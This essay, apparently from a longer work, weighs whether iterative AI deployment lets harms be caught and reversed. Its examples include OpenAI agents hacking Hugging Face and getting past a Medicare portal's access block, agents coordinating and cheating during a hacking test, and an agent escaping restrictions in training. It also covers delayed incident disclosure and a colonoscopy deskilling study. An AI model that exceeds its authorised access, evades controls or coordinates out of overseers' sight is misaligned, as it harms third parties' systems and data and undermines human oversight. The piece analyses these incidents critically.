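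If staff had stopped the test on 27 June, they would have had two weeks to investigate before the attack. OpenAI admitted, according to Axios, that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Part of the problem was that the people who led the response in July didn't know how much the agents were communicating, although colleagues had seen some of this communication in May.

These events give some support to Paul Christiano's argument about gradual progress, because small failures came before the large one and people noticed them. But his argument also depends on people recognising small failures as warnings. An agent leaving a note in the wrong place probably looked like a nuisance to a busy engineer, and it is much easier to see what the note meant after a break-in.

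OpenAI confirmed from the incident that training had rewarded some cheating, and learned that the agents rarely gave up on tasks that seemed impossible. The hacking test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. OpenAI could have counted the unsolved tasks beforehand and watched them more closely.

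The company could undo only part of the damage. It locked away the research model and delayed some of its training. But according to Axios, the agents had already downloaded four of Hugging Face's private code repositories, and other agents copied some private test data to a public page. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face found the agents had reached no customer content beyond five datasets, so the harm could have been worse.

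Outsiders still know more about the attack than about the missed warnings. OpenAI asked the AI safety groups METR and Redwood Research to analyse only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Their analysis therefore can't explain why nobody stopped the tests in May or June.

### Twelve weeks before Australia knew

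On 18 June, about three weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, another OpenAI agent entered an Australian government portal without permission. The portal publishes statistics about Medicare, the country's public health insurance. The agent was researching spending on medicines. When the portal blocked its access to some information, the agent got around the restriction.

The harm seems to have been small. The agent obtained health statistics about groups of people and the names of internal files, and OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patients' records, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor". The delays are more worrying, because they could have been just as long if the harm had been serious.

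Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the events from emails and text messages that the government released in November. OpenAI's security team had documented the intrusion by 12 August. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address for security tips from the public. Staff there saw the email about 36 hours later, confirmed the weakness on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office learned of the breach on 19 September and the public on 24 September.

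In Australian time, 88 days passed between the intrusion and the closure of the portal. For up to 54 of those days, nobody at OpenAI or in the Australian government seems to have known about the intrusion. OpenAI then knew for another 29 days before telling the agency, which took five days to act, so a faster response in Australia would have helped very little.

Iterative deployment is supposed to give institutions time to adjust to one model before the next arrives, but OpenAI also launched GPT-6 Astra during those 29 days, before the institution knew it had anything to adjust to.

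The Australian government did not detect the intrusion on its own. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the investigation would also examine why the government's systems had missed it. People who are harmed may not notice and so may not complain, contrary to what supporters of early release sometimes assume. Complaints worked for GPT-4o because users could read the model's answers, but the owner of a website may not know that an agent went where it shouldn't.

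The Australian government and OpenAI gave different accounts even after both had looked into the incident. Marles said the agents' visits to three other Australian government sites appeared "entirely normal". Four days later, OpenAI listed those sites among the ones its models had accessed in unauthorised ways. The two may define unauthorised access differently, but the first account of an incident does often change.

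### The search through old records

OpenAI found the Medicare intrusion only because the Hugging Face break-in had prompted it to search its old records. The scale of that search suggests how hard it is to reconstruct afterwards what agents did. Zahn reports in *OpenAI has notified over 100 organizations about its own AI agents* that the company is working through about 50 petabytes of data, which a person would need around 66 million years to read. AI models narrow down the possible cases, and human investigators examine those that remain. The work occupies about 7,000 specialised chips and costs more than half a million dollars a day. A hospital that wanted to search its own AI agents' records would have far less money and computing power to do it.

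By 26 September OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations. It sends a notice if a model got around an organisation's security controls or disrupted its services, or if OpenAI is unsure whether the model was allowed to see some information. OpenAI says a notice doesn't mean that the model saw private information or compromised a system. Some agents had only posted messages on other people's websites. Dnews therefore overstated what OpenAI disclosed when it described the organisations as broken into or damaged.

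As of October, OpenAI's review had found no second case as serious as Hugging Face, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI alerts more than 100 groups about rogue AI agent activity*. That is mildly reassuring, but OpenAI had searched for only about a month and expected the search to take months and turn up more cases, some of them months old. Outsiders also sometimes find cases before OpenAI does. In September, researchers discovered OpenAI's agents swapping information on a German programming wiki, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026).

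It is also unclear how much OpenAI shares of what it learns. California sued the company on 16 November, alleging that it had publicly reported 27 incidents in which it lost control of agents but told investigators about more than 80. Smalley's *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (2026) reports that the state also accuses the company of refusing to give details of all the incidents it knows about. No court has tested these claims, and an incident is not necessarily a successful attack. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reported OpenAI's reply that it had made an "extensive and transparent effort" and that the suit singled it out for a problem at every major laboratory.

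If the numbers are right, other developers, regulators and possible victims could have learned from only about a third of the incidents. Advocates of early release promise that society will learn along with the company. Society can do so only if companies publish their failures even when a lawsuit might follow, and that probably requires a legal duty to report them.

The complaint also contains some evidence that detection has improved. On 20 September an agent escaped its restrictions during a training run, and OpenAI's systems flagged it within minutes. But the state alleges, according to IBTimes UK, that the run continued for two more hours, until human reviewers stepped in. On this account, OpenAI had cut the time it took to notice a problem from weeks to minutes, but still took long enough to act that an agent could do a lot.

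Outside evaluators might notice what the company's staff overlook. In November OpenAI gave four organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, access to internal models, training data and monitoring systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would detect it. Such evaluators could have been useful in May, when only people inside the company could see the problem.

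### Skills that fade unnoticed

Harm can also build up in the people who use a system. A doctor who relies on AI to spot a disease may become worse at spotting it alone. Budzyń and colleagues examined this possibility in a 2025 study published in *The Lancet Gastroenterology and Hepatology*. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes the study's design and results.

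The researchers studied colonoscopies, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. A standard measure of quality is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. Four centres in Poland had introduced AI that points out possible growths. The researchers compared records of examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after.

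Nineteen experienced doctors performed these 1,443 examinations. They found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before AI was introduced and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards. At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more of the later patients. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so the true effect could be small or very large.

The study doesn't prove that AI caused the fall, because nobody assigned doctors or patients at random and the two periods covered different parts of the year. The patients may also have differed, for instance if doctors with access to the AI tended to use it for particular kinds of patient. The fall remained when the researchers adjusted for other factors, and *Artificial intelligence in advanced endoscopic imaging* adds that differences in patients and procedures should have made detection more likely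 in the later period. This makes other explanations less likely, but researchers can adjust only for what the records contain.

The study also does not show that patients were worse off overall, because the AI may have found more growths in assisted examinations than doctors missed in the others. The loss matters when the AI is unavailable, makes a mistake or has to be withdrawn.

*Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of deskilling only in this study. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues have since examined the question in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (2026), a prospective trial, which follows doctors forward in time instead of relying on old records. They included doctors with different levels of experience and looked for learning as well as deskilling. Looking for both makes sense, because software that points out growths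 might also teach a beginner where to look.

Even if AI did cause the whole decline in Poland, the doctors might never have noticed, because neither they nor their patients see the growths that are missed. A single centre, with a quarter of the patients, would usually have been unable to distinguish a fall of six percentage points from chance. The pattern became visible only because researchers pooled four centres' records and looked for a decline. The harm may therefore have appeared within months of adoption without being visible to anyone who could correct it.

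### Learning without a public release

Developers can learn from small-scale use without releasing a model to the public. The incidents described earlier, which OpenAI turned into safety tests, came from limited use inside the company. OpenAI later replayed some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, and says that its new controls caught far more of the bad actions, according to IT Brief New Zealand. But OpenAI was testing its own controls on a small set of cases it already knew about, so a new kind of misbehaviour might still get through.

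Some dangers are too serious to discover through use at any scale. One is that language models could help untrained people carry out dangerous laboratory work. Hong and colleagues (2026) studied this in a randomised trial with 153 novices. Of those with access to language models, 5.2% completed the core sequence of laboratory tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without.

The trial found no apparent benefit from the models, which is good evidence against a dramatic effect but weak evidence against a moderate one. With groups of roughly equal size, the reported percentages mean that about four people succeeded in one group and five in the other. A trial of this size would probably have missed a doubling of the novices' chance of success.

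The trial also tested models from the middle of 2025. Between GPT-5, released that August, and GPT-6 Astra, the time horizon on METR's software tasks grew roughly 11-fold. Progress on software tasks doesn't translate directly into help in a laboratory, where a novice still has to handle the equipment. But it would be reckless to treat the trial's result as evidence that the models of late 2026 are safe in this respect.

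A laboratory study can identify risks without the harm of discovering them after release, but like the tests of AI scribes, its results may be out of date by the time they are published. The method stays useful for longer, because researchers could repeat the same tasks with each generation of models and see whether the gap between the two groups grows. This would give developers a warning before release.

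### What people can undo

The value of noticing a harm depends on what people can still do about it. How much they can undo varies a great deal between kinds of release and adoption:

| | What people can undo | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| A model on the developer's servers | The developer can restore an earlier version for everyone, in about a day for GPT-4o | Advice that users followed, and anything agents did to other people's systems |
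| A model whose weights are public | The developer can publish a repaired version | Every copy of the faulty one that someone keeps |
| Habits that users have formed | A hospital can withdraw the tool and retrain its staff | Weakened skills, for an unknown time |
| An institution rebuilt around AI | Managers can bring back the old procedure if they kept the staff and records for it | Much of the cost, and jobs that no longer exist |

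Anyone who downloads a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can run the model without its developer. After the GPT-4o episode, a commentator quoted by the Marketing AI Institute correctly observed that nobody could have rolled back an open model in this way. But open weights also let users avoid bad updates. A hospital with its own copy keeps the version it tested until it chooses to change it. A developer that hosts its model can more easily impose a bad update on everyone, and the flattering update reached ChatGPT's users within two days whether they wanted it or not.

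A quick rollback also works only if the fault is in the model itself. OpenAI could switch off the agents that broke into Hugging Face, but it could not restore the secrecy of data they had posted on a public page.

A product that is easy to switch off can still be hard to give up, because its users form habits around it. If the Polish result is right, doctors at a centre that switched off its AI after three months would at first have found adenomas in about 22.4% of patients, down from 28.4% before they began using it. The study does not show whether they would have recovered, or how quickly.

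Institutions are probably even harder to change back, although there is less evidence about them. Hospitals came to depend even on Epic's sepsis model, which was a single alarm. Such dependence grows with time, so slow harms tend to be harder to reverse as well as harder to notice.

Gans's case for fast adoption requires that the harm can be discovered only through use and that people can reverse the adoption. The GPT-4o update comes closest to meeting both conditions, though a better test would have caught the flattery earlier. The Hugging Face break-in counts against releasing models publicly in order to learn, since OpenAI had the evidence before any release and failed to act on it. The Medicare intrusion counts against relying on the people affected to raise the alarm. The endoscopy study partly supports learning by doing, because no test of the software alone could have revealed a change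 in the doctors. But it also counts against the claim that people notice such harms early enough to correct them easily.

A hospital is more likely to notice a risk in time if it decides what to measure before it adopts a system. It could record how many adenomas each doctor finds without AI, then keep some examinations unassisted after adoption and continue recording. If it waits until someone suspects a problem, it will have no earlier figures to compare with. It would have to share its results with other hospitals, since one hospital's numbers are too small. Patients in the unassisted examinations might miss out on a benefit, so the hospital should keep their number as low as the comparison allows.
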